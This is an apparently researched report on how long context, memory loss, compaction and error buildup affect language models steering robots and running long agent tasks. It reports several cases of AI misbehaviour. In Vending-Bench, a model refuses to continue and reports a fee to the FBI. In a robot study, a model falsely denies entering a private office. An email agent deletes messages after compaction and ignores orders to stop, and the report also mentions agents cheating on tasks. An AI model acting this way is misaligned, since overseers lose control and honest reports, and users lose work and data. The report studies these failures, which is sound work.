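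A fair comparison would give the same models both the text version of the cup game and a long video version in which some cups are in view and some are not. Trials that shorten the history of a model steering a robot are closer to real use, but they measure the whole system rather than memory alone. A harness could also record each change as a line of text when it happens. This would turn much of the video problem back into the text problem, provided that some part of the system detects the change in time.

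## What happens when a general-purpose model steers a robot with its whole history in view?

Berman and colleagues tested this in July 2026 by deleting most of the models' history while they worked. The models used a robot arm to attempt 40 simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. In one condition, the harness kept the full history. In the other two, it kept only the first 10 turns and either the last 12 or the last 6. Each model tried every task five times per condition, making 200 trials in each. Most models did about as well without the missing turns, and some did better.

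### What the deleted turns were worth

A robot run can take hundreds of turns and fill the context with hundreds of images and hundreds of thousands of tokens. At turn 200, a model with the shortest history could read only 16 turns, or 8% of the run so far. If success had depended on remembering the whole run in detail, it should have fallen sharply with so short a history.

Only Claude Opus 4.6 got significantly worse when old turns were removed. Berman and colleagues suspect that it keeps learning useful habits during a run and loses them along with those turns, while Claude Mythos Preview, generally the strongest model in the study, has those habits from the start. They think the weaker models improved because old turns had been confusing them, a problem known as context rot. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test them.

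The researchers kept the first turns in every condition because, when they dropped the first turn, models stopped following basic conventions and went around in loops. Some of the old history was therefore essential, though a page of instructions could probably hold that kind of information. The first turns also showed the kitchen before the robot moved anything, so even the shortest history included the original layout.

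The main limitation is that these tasks hardly require memory. Berman and colleagues call them mostly Markovian in principle, meaning the current observation should nearly be enough to choose the next action. The result is good evidence that a long history adds little to such tasks, but it doesn't show what would happen if the robot had to count scoops or return a bowl to a place it left 100 turns earlier.

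How the models controlled the arm also matters, but Berman and colleagues don't specify this for the test. If the models controlled it directly, they probably succeeded rarely, since the best direct-control result in the main experiments was 5.5%, or 11 of 200 trials. Successes would have to fall from 11 to about 2 for the drop to be statistically significant, so a model could lose half its successes without the test detecting it. If the models instead supervised a VLA, their success rates were higher and the test was more sensitive. At a success rate of 50%, for example, 200 trials can detect a drop of about ten percentage points. But the VLA would then have proposed the motions, leaving less for the language model's history to influence.

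A single significant drop could also be luck, since ten comparisons at the usual 5% threshold produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. The researchers also report in the study's appendix that the software that ran the Claude models couldn't delete older images turn by turn, but they don't explain how the truncated runs got around this.

### Retries and practice

The models made better use of their history when it consisted of earlier attempts at the same problem. Berman and colleagues gave them simple control tasks, including balancing a pendulum and playing TwinFlipper, a pinball-like game invented for the study so that no model could have seen it before. Most Claude models did about equally poorly on their first attempts, but Opus 4.5 and 4.6 improved much more on later attempts than the older Opus 4 and 4.1.

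In another test, the model received a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write every movement command before a four-legged robot took its first step, with no camera and no chance to correct mistakes. Models generally struggled at first, but all of them improved after a few practice runs. Mythos Preview did well after a single example, while the Opus models needed several.

On a harder, longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed a trial, even after twenty practice runs. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models learn a specific sequence and are not yet general planners. But the length of the course may explain part of the failure. If each command has a 90% chance of being right, a sequence of 5 commands works 59% of the time and a sequence of 20 works 12%. Practice runs would help only if the model could tell from them which commands went wrong.

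### Is the limit memory or perception?

Berman and colleagues also asked models to walk a real four-legged robot once around an office hallway, using only its camera. Every model failed, whatever harness or extra help the team tried. Some models missed the opening to the next corridor and walked the robot past it. Others acted as if they had already turned into the corridor when they hadn't, then turned again and went the wrong way.

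The first of these mistakes is a failure of perception. The second is harder to classify, because the model had a record of its commands but misjudged where they had taken the robot. The simulated walking tests are relevant here because the most useful aid in them was a compass, which added the robot's heading in degrees as text next to each camera image. It raised the score of every configuration the team tested.

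A robot's heading is its starting direction plus all the turns it has made since. The model's history records the turns it commanded, which may differ from the turns the robot made, so adding them up can give the wrong heading. If each turn comes out 5° short, the total is off by 90° after 18 turns, enough to mistake one corridor for another. A longer record of commands can't correct this error. The model has to work out the true heading from the images or get it from a sensor. The compass reading takes only a few tokens and is a small part of a belief state, the running estimate that can replace a full history.

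The same study has stronger evidence that perception was a problem when the model controlled the robot arm. One aid let the model place a cursor on the image from the gripper's camera and read which object was there and how far away it was. This raised Mythos Preview's success rate on a set of ten tasks from 6% to 32%, even though the cursor gave no information about the past. Depth maps and object outlines made almost no difference, perhaps because the model still had to find the relevant part of the image.

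Memory seems to matter more when the robot walks around. Berman and colleagues identify tracking the robot's position as the main bottleneck then. Replacing the forward view with a camera behind the robot raised Mythos Preview's score by 10.7 points out of 100 and Opus 4.7's by 5.8. The change helped mostly on tasks that required the model to track its own position over time, such as visiting colored targets in order. It made no difference to Opus 4.6 and older models, or made them slightly worse.

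In the July results, the arm mostly needed better measurements of what was in front of it, while the walking robot needed a better estimate of where it was. A longer history would improve that estimate only if the model could accurately infer the robot's movement from old images.

### A million tokens of demonstrations

Two older studies from Google DeepMind filled the context with a different kind of history. *LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2025) put up to a million tokens of expert demonstrations into the context of models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and o1. The tasks were chess, tic-tac-toe, crosswords, a simple grid world, an Atari game and making a simulated cheetah run. The number of complete demonstrations ranged from zero to 512, depending on the task and model.

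More demonstrations usually made little difference. A few models improved steadily on a few tasks as the number grew, while two got worse at crosswords. In a control experiment, the context held a single demonstration identical to the test, so the model only had to replay it. All but one model did this well. The models could evidently find and copy a demonstration, but they mostly couldn't work out from hundreds of demonstrations how to act in a new situation.

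In the Atari game, no model did better than random button presses. The models tended to repeat their last action, and holding down the fire button in this game produces only one shot. This repetition resembles the copycat problem in imitation learning, although nobody had trained these models on recordings of the game. It is also some evidence for the earlier suspicion that a log full of one command can lead a language model to repeat it. However, Ruoss and colleagues also found that including the model's previous actions in the context mostly improved performance.

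These results date from December 2024, and current models are far better at using long inputs. It is still worth testing whether a model can learn from a demonstration as well as find it.

### A filmed tour of an office

In the other study, *Mobility VLA*, Chiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) drove a real wheeled robot around an office of 836 square meters. They kept the whole tour in the context of Gemini 1.5 Pro, as 948 images covering about 16 minutes. Someone could then hold up a plastic bin and ask, "Where should I return this?" The model answered with the number of the tour image closest to the right place. A conventional program located the robot on a map built from the same video and drove it there.

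On the real robot, the model picked a correct image for 80% of both plain requests and requests that needed some reasoning, and for 85% of those that came with a picture, but for only 40% of those about small objects. The program then steered the robot to every place the model chose, even though the team had filmed the tour months earlier and furniture had moved since.

This is one of the clearest cases in which a longer context helped a robot. In a separate test of how well the model chose the image, the team compared tours with one image every five seconds and tours with one every second. With one image per second, success rose from 60% to 90% on requests with a picture and from 67% to 86% on those that needed reasoning. It stayed at 95% on plain requests. The test had only 10 requests with a picture and 15 that needed reasoning, so each gain amounts to about three requests.

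The researchers then had Gemini itself steer a simulated version of the robot. At every step, Gemini's context held the entire tour, the same 948 images that had been enough for choosing a destination. It never reached the goal, while the system with the map reached it 90% of the time. Gemini nearly always moved forward, whatever the camera showed, and each step of about a meter took 26 seconds.

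The tour is also an easy kind of history for a language model because nothing in it changes, so choosing an image is a recall task. The robot's position did change, but the program kept track of it.

### Drones with five remembered actions

At the other extreme, a controller can have almost no history. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced DroneCATS, a benchmark in which a language model flies a drone to a target. At each step the model gets the instruction, the current camera image and its last five actions. It can fly toward a point in the image, rotate, stop to think or declare that it has arrived.

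Gemini 3.7 Flash reached a stationary target and declared its arrival in 87.5% of simulated flights when the target was in view at the start, and in 67.5% when it was behind the drone. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 57.5% and 47.5%. Both models did worse when they had to search, but they kept most of their success rate with a record of only five actions. One reason may be that the drone can rotate up to 90° at a time, so five actions can cover a full sweep of the surroundings, though not a search through several rooms.

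Small models had trouble declaring that they had arrived, a problem that memory can't explain. Qwen3.5-9B got close enough to the target in 63% of its flights but succeeded in only 21%, mostly because it didn't declare its arrival. The instruction to do so was in the context at every step, so even a short context doesn't guarantee that a model will act on what is in it. How often a model declared its arrivals closely matched its score on SysBench, a text test of whether models keep following standing instructions.

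Park and colleagues also compared two ways of flying four drones at once. In the first, one model received all four camera images in a single context and returned four actions. In the second, the model acted as a commander and wrote orders for four pilots, each with its own context. Every pilot was Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 2.

| Model | Flies all four drones from one context | Commands four pilots |
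|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 50.0% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.7% | 86.7% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 53.3% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5 | 13.3% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.7% | 53.3% |

The third row is the fairest comparison because it uses the same model for the commander and the pilots. Its 23-point gain still has several possible causes. The fleet moved about 29 times a minute with separate pilots and 8 times with one shared context, and the commander also worked from a map. The shared context itself caused trouble for some smaller models. In 75% of its movement commands, Qwen3.5-27B sent all four drones to the same point in their images, although each camera showed something different. The strongest models almost never did this.

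In the hardest task, the drones had to find three numbers, add them and fly down the corridor marked with the sum. In one successful flight, three drones stayed parked in front of the numbers they had read while the fourth flew to the corridor, so the commander could still see all three numbers when it added them. Gemini 3.7 Flash also succeeded in five of six flights when commanding only two real drones, which couldn't stay parked in front of all three numbers.

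Gemini 3.7 Flash flew a single real drone and reached stationary targets in nine of ten flights. In ten other flights with a moving target, it lost the target every time, largely because it responded too slowly.

### GPT-6 Astra and other newer models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, two months after Berman and colleagues published their study. Williams's *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026) describes an early demonstration in which Astra used a cheap robot arm to paint the Golden Gate Bridge, with impressive results after five iterations.

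The Galbot team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports that Astra, steering a simulated arm directly, completed 49 of 50 trials on ten mostly simple tasks. On ten harder tasks for two arms, it completed 13 of 50. The best score for direct control in July was 5.5%, though on different tasks. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese press, reports a test on real two-armed robots by the company XDOF. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of trials across 16 tasks, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. Claude models have also improved. Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at NVIDIA, posted in October that Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly ahead of Astra in that team's tests, according to 未尽研究's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026).

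One of the harder two-arm tasks separates memory from movement better than anything in the July study. The robot had to imitate a sorting sequence, which presumably required remembering the order of the steps. Astra alone scored 0 out of 100, and the VLA π0.5 alone had a published score of 1.6. When Astra reviewed and corrected the motions that π0.5 proposed, the pair scored 53. The exact figure means little with only five runs per setup, but Astra could apparently identify the next step and couldn't carry it out unaided.

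The Galbot team also had Astra find its way through simulated buildings with one camera and no compass or map. It reached the goal in 46 of 50 runs with step-by-step directions, and in 41 of 50 runs where it had to search for an object. These results look much better than the July models' attempts to get around an office, but the simulated robot turned in fixed steps of 30°, so Astra could work out its heading from the record of commands. A real robot whose feet slip has more need of a compass.

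The team found that Astra had trouble using its search history to change course. Its path lengths are consistent with this but don't prove it. In successful runs with directions, the shortest route was on average 84% as long as the one Astra took, compared with 53% in successful object searches. But any robot has to explore when it doesn't know where the object is, and LightNav-0, a policy trained for navigation, had a similar figure of 57%, so most of the extra distance may come from searching rather than forgetting.

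### What kind of history helps Astra

In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) let Astra steer simulated arms with its full record of observations, actions and results in context. Astra could also retrieve any earlier observation by number. They then added a demonstration of the same task in a somewhat different scene, and varied the form of the demonstration.

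| What the demonstration contained | Success in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| No demonstration | 64% |
| First and last images | 46% |
| Series of images | 64% |
| Written steps | 78% |
| Series of images and recorded motions | 82% |
| Written steps and recorded motions | 82% |
| All three | 86% |

Unlike most models in LMAct, Astra clearly benefited from a demonstration, but a series of images alone did not help. In one run without a demonstration, it kept reaching into a microwave from above and hitting the door. When given recorded motions, it adapted the demonstrated path to the new scene, turning the arm and reaching inside. The fall to 46% with two images could be due to chance, although Zhou and colleagues suggest that a few images of a different scene can mislead the model.

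Better measurements helped about as much as better demonstrations. Telling Astra the position and angle of its cameras raised success on another set of tasks from 47.5% to 60%. On tasks that depend on touch, numbers helped more than extra images, as with the compass. Astra succeeded 14% of the time with camera images alone, 30% with images from touch sensors added, and 50% with the measured forces added as text instead.

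None of this required a very long window. A run without a demonstration used about 1.2 million tokens, but that total counts the history again each time the model rereads it, which it does at every call. An average run had 23 actions, so the model used about 50,000 tokens per action. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes a more selective approach. Astra studies successful demonstrations beforehand and condenses them into a fixed package of guidance, reference motions and recovery procedures. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduces a benchmark with a similar rule, where each model practices a task five times and is then tested on ten new scenes with only the notes and code it wrote.

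A small test by Toloka, a company that sells AI training data, shows how useful Astra can be without much history. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) describes a real robot that had to pick the right one of three objects and put it in the right one of two containers, a task that requires almost no memory. Astra succeeded in 90% of 20 fixed scenes when it steered from the camera images, at about $5 per run. A conventional system of object detection and motion planning succeeded in 30%. The difference is too large to be luck, but the test comes from one vendor's laboratory, and Astra wrote the conventional system, which nearly always failed on oddly shaped objects such as clamps.

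The scores from July therefore no longer show what a general-purpose model can do with a robot. It is less clear whether the finding about history still holds. Mythos Preview's results suggest that stronger models need less of their history because they start out with the right habits, but Astra's near-perfect recall of long texts suggests that it could get more from a long history than any of the July models. The main experiments with Astra vary the demonstrations and the sensors but not how much of its own history the model keeps. To settle the question, someone would have to repeat the truncation test with a current model, on tasks where the deleted turns hold the only record of something the robot needs.

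## How do errors build up when a model acts for hours?

A model that makes one decision every five seconds makes 1,000 decisions in 83 minutes and 5,760 in an eight-hour shift. Over that many decisions, a mistake that is rare in any single decision becomes likely to happen at least once.

The simplest calculation assumes that each step succeeds with the same probability p, that no step affects another, and that any error ruins the job:

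chance of n steps without an error = pⁿ

| Reliability per step | 1,000 steps | 5,760 steps | Steps until the chance falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Under 0.01% | Practically zero | 69 |
| 99.9% | 37% | 0.3% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 90% | 56% | 6,931 |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets a model run about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that this gain is hard to see in tests of short tasks. Raising accuracy per step from 99.9% to 99.99% hardly changes a score on single steps, but over an eight-hour shift it turns near-certain failure into a better than even chance of success.

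Context rot would make the error rate rise during the run. Suppose it climbs evenly from 0.01% at the start to 0.1% at step 1,000. The average rate is 0.055%, which gives an expected 0.55 errors per run, and the chance of a run with no errors is about e^−0.55, or 58%. If the error rate had stayed at 0.01%, the chance would have been 90%.

The formula leaves out recovery. A robot that drops a sponge can usually pick it up again. A robot with 99.9% reliability per step completes 1,000 steps 90% of the time if it notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten, compared with 37% if it repairs none.

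It also leaves out links between errors. These links matter a great deal when the robot could have recovered from the first error, but make no difference if that error ends the job. A planner that wrongly records that a stove is off will misjudge every later step that depends on the stove, and has less reason to check it again.

### Mistakes in the log

Sinha and colleagues tested whether one mistake makes the next more likely. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 common words. In each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Qwen3 32B almost always got the first addition right, but by turn 15 its chance of having made no errors was below half.

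The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. When every earlier answer was right, the largest models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its last total, even if that total was wrong, so the drop isn't just an old error carried forward. The paper calls this effect self-conditioning.

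The proposed explanation for self-conditioning is that training teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a log full of errors is likely to continue with another error. This makes self-conditioning similar to the copycat problem. Suppose a robot's log shows that it closed its gripper too early on ten wet plates. A model with this weakness would be more likely to close it too early on the eleventh, even if the camera image clearly shows where the plate is.

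Models that reason in writing before they answer did much better. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all correct. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer rather than the likely one, or they may have had less to imitate because their reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in the context. Most leading models can now reason this way, so self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem than it was in 2025. But reasoning takes time, and turning it off to make a robot react faster may bring the problem back.

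The evidence from more realistic tasks is less conclusive. Sinha and colleagues read labeled failures from ALFWorld, a text simulation in which a model does household chores, and judged that about 48% resembled self-conditioning. In one of these, an early note by the model omitted where it had been and what it had done there, and so did all its later notes. A model can repeat a mistake for other reasons, such as not knowing a better way, so the true share may be lower.

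### Old observations and failed actions

Observations in the context can become out of date. If an image from 9:10 shows a glass on the lower shelf and someone moves the glass at 9:30, the model may rely on the old image and send the arm to the lower shelf.

The best-documented failures of this kind come from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which language models ran a simulated vending machine business, starting with $500. The model ordered stock by email and sent a second model, which stood in for a human or robot worker, to fill the machine. Suppliers confirmed each order with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, models from several companies assumed the goods had already arrived, although they might come later in the day. When restocking failed, the models often looked for another problem to solve instead of checking the storage again later.

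In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods came, and concluded that the supplier had taken the money and sent nothing. Long after the goods had arrived, it was still emailing the supplier every day threatening legal action, and it cut the deadline in these emails from 30 days to one second.

Those emails also show a model repeating an action that has already failed. OpenAI's o3-mini did this in a simpler way. It wrote that it would use the command for moving to the next day but never issued it. The harness reminded it to continue, but it was unable to issue a proper command for about 1,300 messages, until the simulation ended.

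The robot equivalent is a gripper that misses a cup, pulls back and reaches for the same empty spot. A record of failed attempts can help, as it did when RoboTTT retried missed screws. But a model can also copy the failed attempts in its record, and o3-mini's record apparently helped keep it stuck.

### Drifting from the goal

In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't restock the machine, concluded that the business had failed and announced that it was closed. When the account was still charged the $2 daily fee, the model reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. It then refused to continue on the grounds that no business existed. In another run, Sonnet blamed poor sales on the machine's location and started looking into permits for a new location.

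A model that acts for hours may drift from its original goal through steps that each make some sense as a response to the one before. A robot told to clear a table might find the dishwasher locked, go looking for the key and end up tidying the drawer it was searching. This may happen because recent events take up most of the context, while the original goal is a few lines among thousands.

Sonnet could clearly run the business, but not every time. Its average result was still the best, at $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task.

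One obvious possible cause is that the context fills up. Backlund and Petersson gave most models the last 30,000 tokens of their history, plus notes they could save and look up. They compared the day a model first reached that limit with the day its sales stopped. The table shows both days for five of the nine models, averaged over each model's runs.

| Model | Context full | Sales stop |
|---|---|---|
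| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Day 51 | Day 102 |
| o3-mini | Day 52 | Day 86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Day 33 | Day 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Day 32 | Day 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Day 111 | Day 25 |

Across all nine models, the correlation between the day the context filled up and the day the model broke down was only 0.167. Some models broke down long before the context was full and others long after, so filling up doesn't seem to have triggered the breakdowns. A full context could still cause harm more slowly, because each new event pushes out an old one that the model may need later. However, GPT-4o mini did worse with larger contexts in tests of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. These sizes are all tiny by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about a window of a million tokens.

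### How current models do

The leading models no longer break down like this. *Vending-Bench 2*, also from Andon Labs, describes a harder version of the test that lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra started with $500 and finished with an average of $15,515. The best models used their tools at a steady rate all year and showed no sign of decline. A simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. If half of those come from the model, it makes about as many decisions as a robot planner would in two to four hours. Some of the improvement is due to the harness, which has better tools for notes and reminders in the new version.

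Models still make small memory errors. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) mentions that models misremember prices "all the time", so the company calls a false price a lie only if the correct one was in the model's context or the model evidently invented the number. A misremembered price may cost some money, but the business keeps running, and pⁿ does not account for this kind of recovery.

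The score also depends on business sense, so a low rank doesn't necessarily mean that a model lost track of its task. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It treated the run as a possible test, and bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers as traps. It also placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts. Even the top models could score much higher. The research group Epoch AI cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year.

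A vending machine business is an easy environment in that it reports most events in text and waits while the model thinks. Andon Labs also tested language models on a real robot in *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), where the models planned household jobs such as passing the butter. The robot was a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled platform. DIGITIMES lists GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the six models tested. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The models struggled most with planning movements in several steps and understanding people. Some turned the robot on the spot until they lost track of which way it was facing. Models with extra training for robotics did no better.

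Those models are now more than a year old, and language models have become much better at controlling robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) puts language models in the top two places of its robot-control index, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. Playground also reports that the share of tasks on five benchmarks that the best system completes in at least four out of five tries grew from a quarter to 43% in three months.

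In the humanoid simulation by Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. No model managed to leave even one piece of laundry in the washing machine. The simulation scores each task separately, so it doesn't show how errors build up over a shift. If tasks were independent, a robot that succeeded at 61% of them would complete five in a row only about 8% of the time. For now, failed tasks would probably disrupt a robot's working day long before the length of its context became a problem.

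### Rules that are still in the context

A model can also break a standing rule it was given hours earlier. Sometimes the rule is still in the context but has less effect than it did at first.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) measured how well models followed several rules over 25 turns. A Mistral Large model obeyed one prohibition 73% of the time at turn 5 and 20% at turn 25. Its compliance with three rules that required an action, such as giving an incident ID, never fell below 93%. Qwen 3.5 397B showed a similar drop on the same prohibition, from 60% to 10%.

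These figures don't fully support the paper's title. Qwen obeyed the other four prohibitions at least 90% of the time throughout, and it broke one of the positive rules more than half the time at every point measured. Still, prohibitions might plausibly lose their effect faster, because each time a model follows a rule to do something, it adds a fresh example to the context, while obeying a prohibition adds none. For example, a robot that must announce each movement has a reminder in every line of its log, but one that must not lift the jug by its handle may have only the original instruction.

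Knowing a rule doesn't help if the model fails to see that it applies. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five recent Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved safely when given a written description of the scenario, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situation. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so these aren't real-world rates. But a false denial is worrying when a model acts for hours, because it leaves a wrong entry in the log that later decisions may rely on.

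A model can also mistake text it sees or reads for an instruction, and that text keeps influencing the model as long as it remains in the context.

### Rules lost in compaction

When the context is nearly full, many harnesses have a model summarize it, then replace it with the summary. This is called compaction, and the model loses any rule that the summary omits.

The best-known case is from February 2026. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had connected an agent called OpenClaw to an email inbox and told it to suggest what to delete but not to act until she told it to. According to Goldman (2026), this had worked for weeks in a test inbox. The real inbox was much larger. In a post quoted by Willison, Yue wrote that its size triggered compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction". The agent began deleting emails and ignored several orders to stop, so Yue ran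 to the computer to shut it down.

The incident is real, but the details rest on Yue's own account. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. Yue wasn't sure of the whole cause. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says she had earlier removed all the instructions to "be proactive" she could find, and wonders whether one was left. Compaction also doesn't obviously explain why the agent ignored the orders to stop, because those orders were new.

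A controlled experiment makes Yue's explanation more credible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b an inbox similar to Yue's and nearly the same instruction. The model deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, a message told it to continue but didn't authorize any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction. The model deleted emails in 37% of the sessions in which the summary dropped the instruction and in 8% of those in which the summary kept it. These percentages are less precise than they look, because the 100 sessions seem to come from 20 inbox runs with five different messages each. Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

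In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found the same pattern in a test of seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. No model broke the rule while it was in context. After compaction, they broke it 30% of the time, compared with 47% when they were never given the rule. Rates after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5. Much of that difference came from the summaries. On a subset of the tasks, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 53% of trials when it worked from a summary written by DeepSeek, compared with 7% when it worked from its own. The summaries in this study were very short, which made them more likely to lose the rule.

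Chen also found that compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organization, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for general safety norms that models tend to follow anyway. A household robot would probably still avoid hitting people after compaction, but it might open a cupboard that its owner had said was off limits. Violations didn't rise when the rule was in the system message, the standing instructions that many harnesses keep word for word. They rose by 50 points when the user gave the rule during the session, as a robot's owner naturally would.

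Compaction can remove rules without lowering the quality of the work. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), models did programming and research tasks that ran for hours. Compacting early rather than late made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But in one set of tasks with three rules against cheating, the first summary left out about one rule on average, and the tenth left out about two. Each summary builds on the last, so a missing rule rarely comes back. On average, Claude Opus 4.6's summaries left out 0.5 rules and GPT-5.3-Codex's left out 2.7, although the harness had told both models to keep constraints. The cheating in these runs started before the first compaction, so the missing rules don't explain it.

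The studies differ on how often rules get lost. Wang and colleagues found that only 17% of their inserted rules survived, while Salle and colleagues found that 81% of users' requirements survived in 44 real coding sessions. The first figure comes mostly from small or older models that had to summarize long conversations unrelated to the rule, so the second is probably closer to what users of good coding agents see. Even in those sessions, the summaries dropped 37% of the instructions about what not to touch, but only 6% of the descriptions of what to build.

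Salle and colleagues explain the steady scores by noting that a programming agent's work stays in its files, which it can reread after compaction. A robot can similarly look at the room again, but it can't see there that it was told to ask before throwing anything away. If compaction drops that rule, a robot clearing out a garage could continue working competently but put the next box in the trash without asking, and nothing in its context would show that this was a mistake.

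A longer window postpones compaction, and a job that fits inside the window never needs it. For jobs that don't fit, the benefit is less clear. Fewer compactions mean fewer chances to lose a rule, but each summary has to cover more material. When Wang and colleagues lengthened the history from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, the summaries stayed about the same size and kept fewer of the rules.

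## How much experience fits in the window, and can the model act on it in time?

Cameras can fill a million-token window in minutes, so the footage from even a short job may not fit. The model also needs time to process the window's contents, and a moving machine may not be able to wait for it to finish.

### How long a million tokens lasts

By default, Gemini models sample video at one frame per second. Google's video guide lists 258 tokens for a detailed frame, while Google's *Media resolution* lists 280 for Gemini 3 and 4, and 70 for the coarser frame they use by default. A still image takes 1,120 tokens by default, so a harness that sends frames as separate images fills the window much faster than one that sends them as video.

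| Tokens per frame, at one frame a second | A million tokens, one camera | A million tokens, four cameras | Eight-hour shift, one camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (video, default) | 4 hours | 60 minutes | 2.0 million tokens |
| 258 (video, detailed) | 65 minutes | 16 minutes | 7.4 million |
| 1,120 (still image, default) | 15 minutes | 4 minutes | 32 million |

These calculations don't set aside any tokens for instructions, sound or the model's own output. A request can also reach its image limit before the window is full. At one image per second, a robot would reach Anthropic's cap of 600 in ten minutes.

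One frame a second can also miss fast events. A glass knocked off a 75-centimeter table hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so the whole fall can happen between two frames. Ten detailed frames a second would capture it, but at that rate one camera would fill the window in six and a half minutes.

Sensor logs also fill the window quickly. A plant that logs 1,000 sensors once a minute, at 8 tokens a reading, fills a million-token window in about two hours. Logs are easier to shrink, though. If only 2% of the readings change noticeably in a typical minute and the harness records only those, the same window holds more than four days of logs.

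Recorded video allows a similar saving. Some newer Gemini models can search a video and load only the parts relevant to a question, which Google says takes up to 88% fewer tokens on long recordings. The search requires extra rounds of reasoning and loading, so it is better suited to questions about events earlier in the day than to decisions that must be made within a second.

### Reading, writing and fetching

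A model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads the input, computes a key and a value for every token in every layer, and stores them in the KV cache. In the second, called decoding, it writes its output one token at a time. For each output token, the hardware fetches the cached keys and values from memory, along with the model's weights, instead of repeating the prefill.

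Prefill gets slow on long inputs because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. Doubling the input roughly quadruples that work, while the rest of the computation only doubles. MiniMax M3, an open-weight model released in June 2026 by the Chinese company MiniMax, has about 428 billion weights and uses about 23 billion of them for each token, according to the company. If a model of that shape used full attention, the comparisons would take as much computation as everything else at about 47,000 tokens, and 21 times as much at a million.

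In *Context Discipline and Performance Correlation* (2026), Ponnusamy, Chandran and Hossain tested an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, on eight data-center chips. When they put 15,000 words of irrelevant text in front of general-knowledge questions, the model took about eight times as long to answer, but its accuracy fell only from 98.5% to 98%. The slowdown is based on an average over only five questions, and the researchers had turned off the reuse of cached results between requests, so it is close to the worst case.

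### The size of the cache

The memory that the cache needs follows from the model's design:

cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 counts the key and the value. Key-value heads are the separate sets of keys and values that each layer keeps, and the head size is the length of each list of numbers. The settings file that MiniMax published for M3 lists 60 layers, 4 key-value heads and a head size of 128. With two bytes per number, each token takes

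2 × 60 × 4 × 128 × 2 = 122,880 bytes

A million tokens take up 123 GB of cache. *MiniMax M3*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, suggests capping the context at 131,072 tokens to save memory, which reduces the cache to 16 GB. Storing the cached numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 makes room for about 1.5 times as many tokens.

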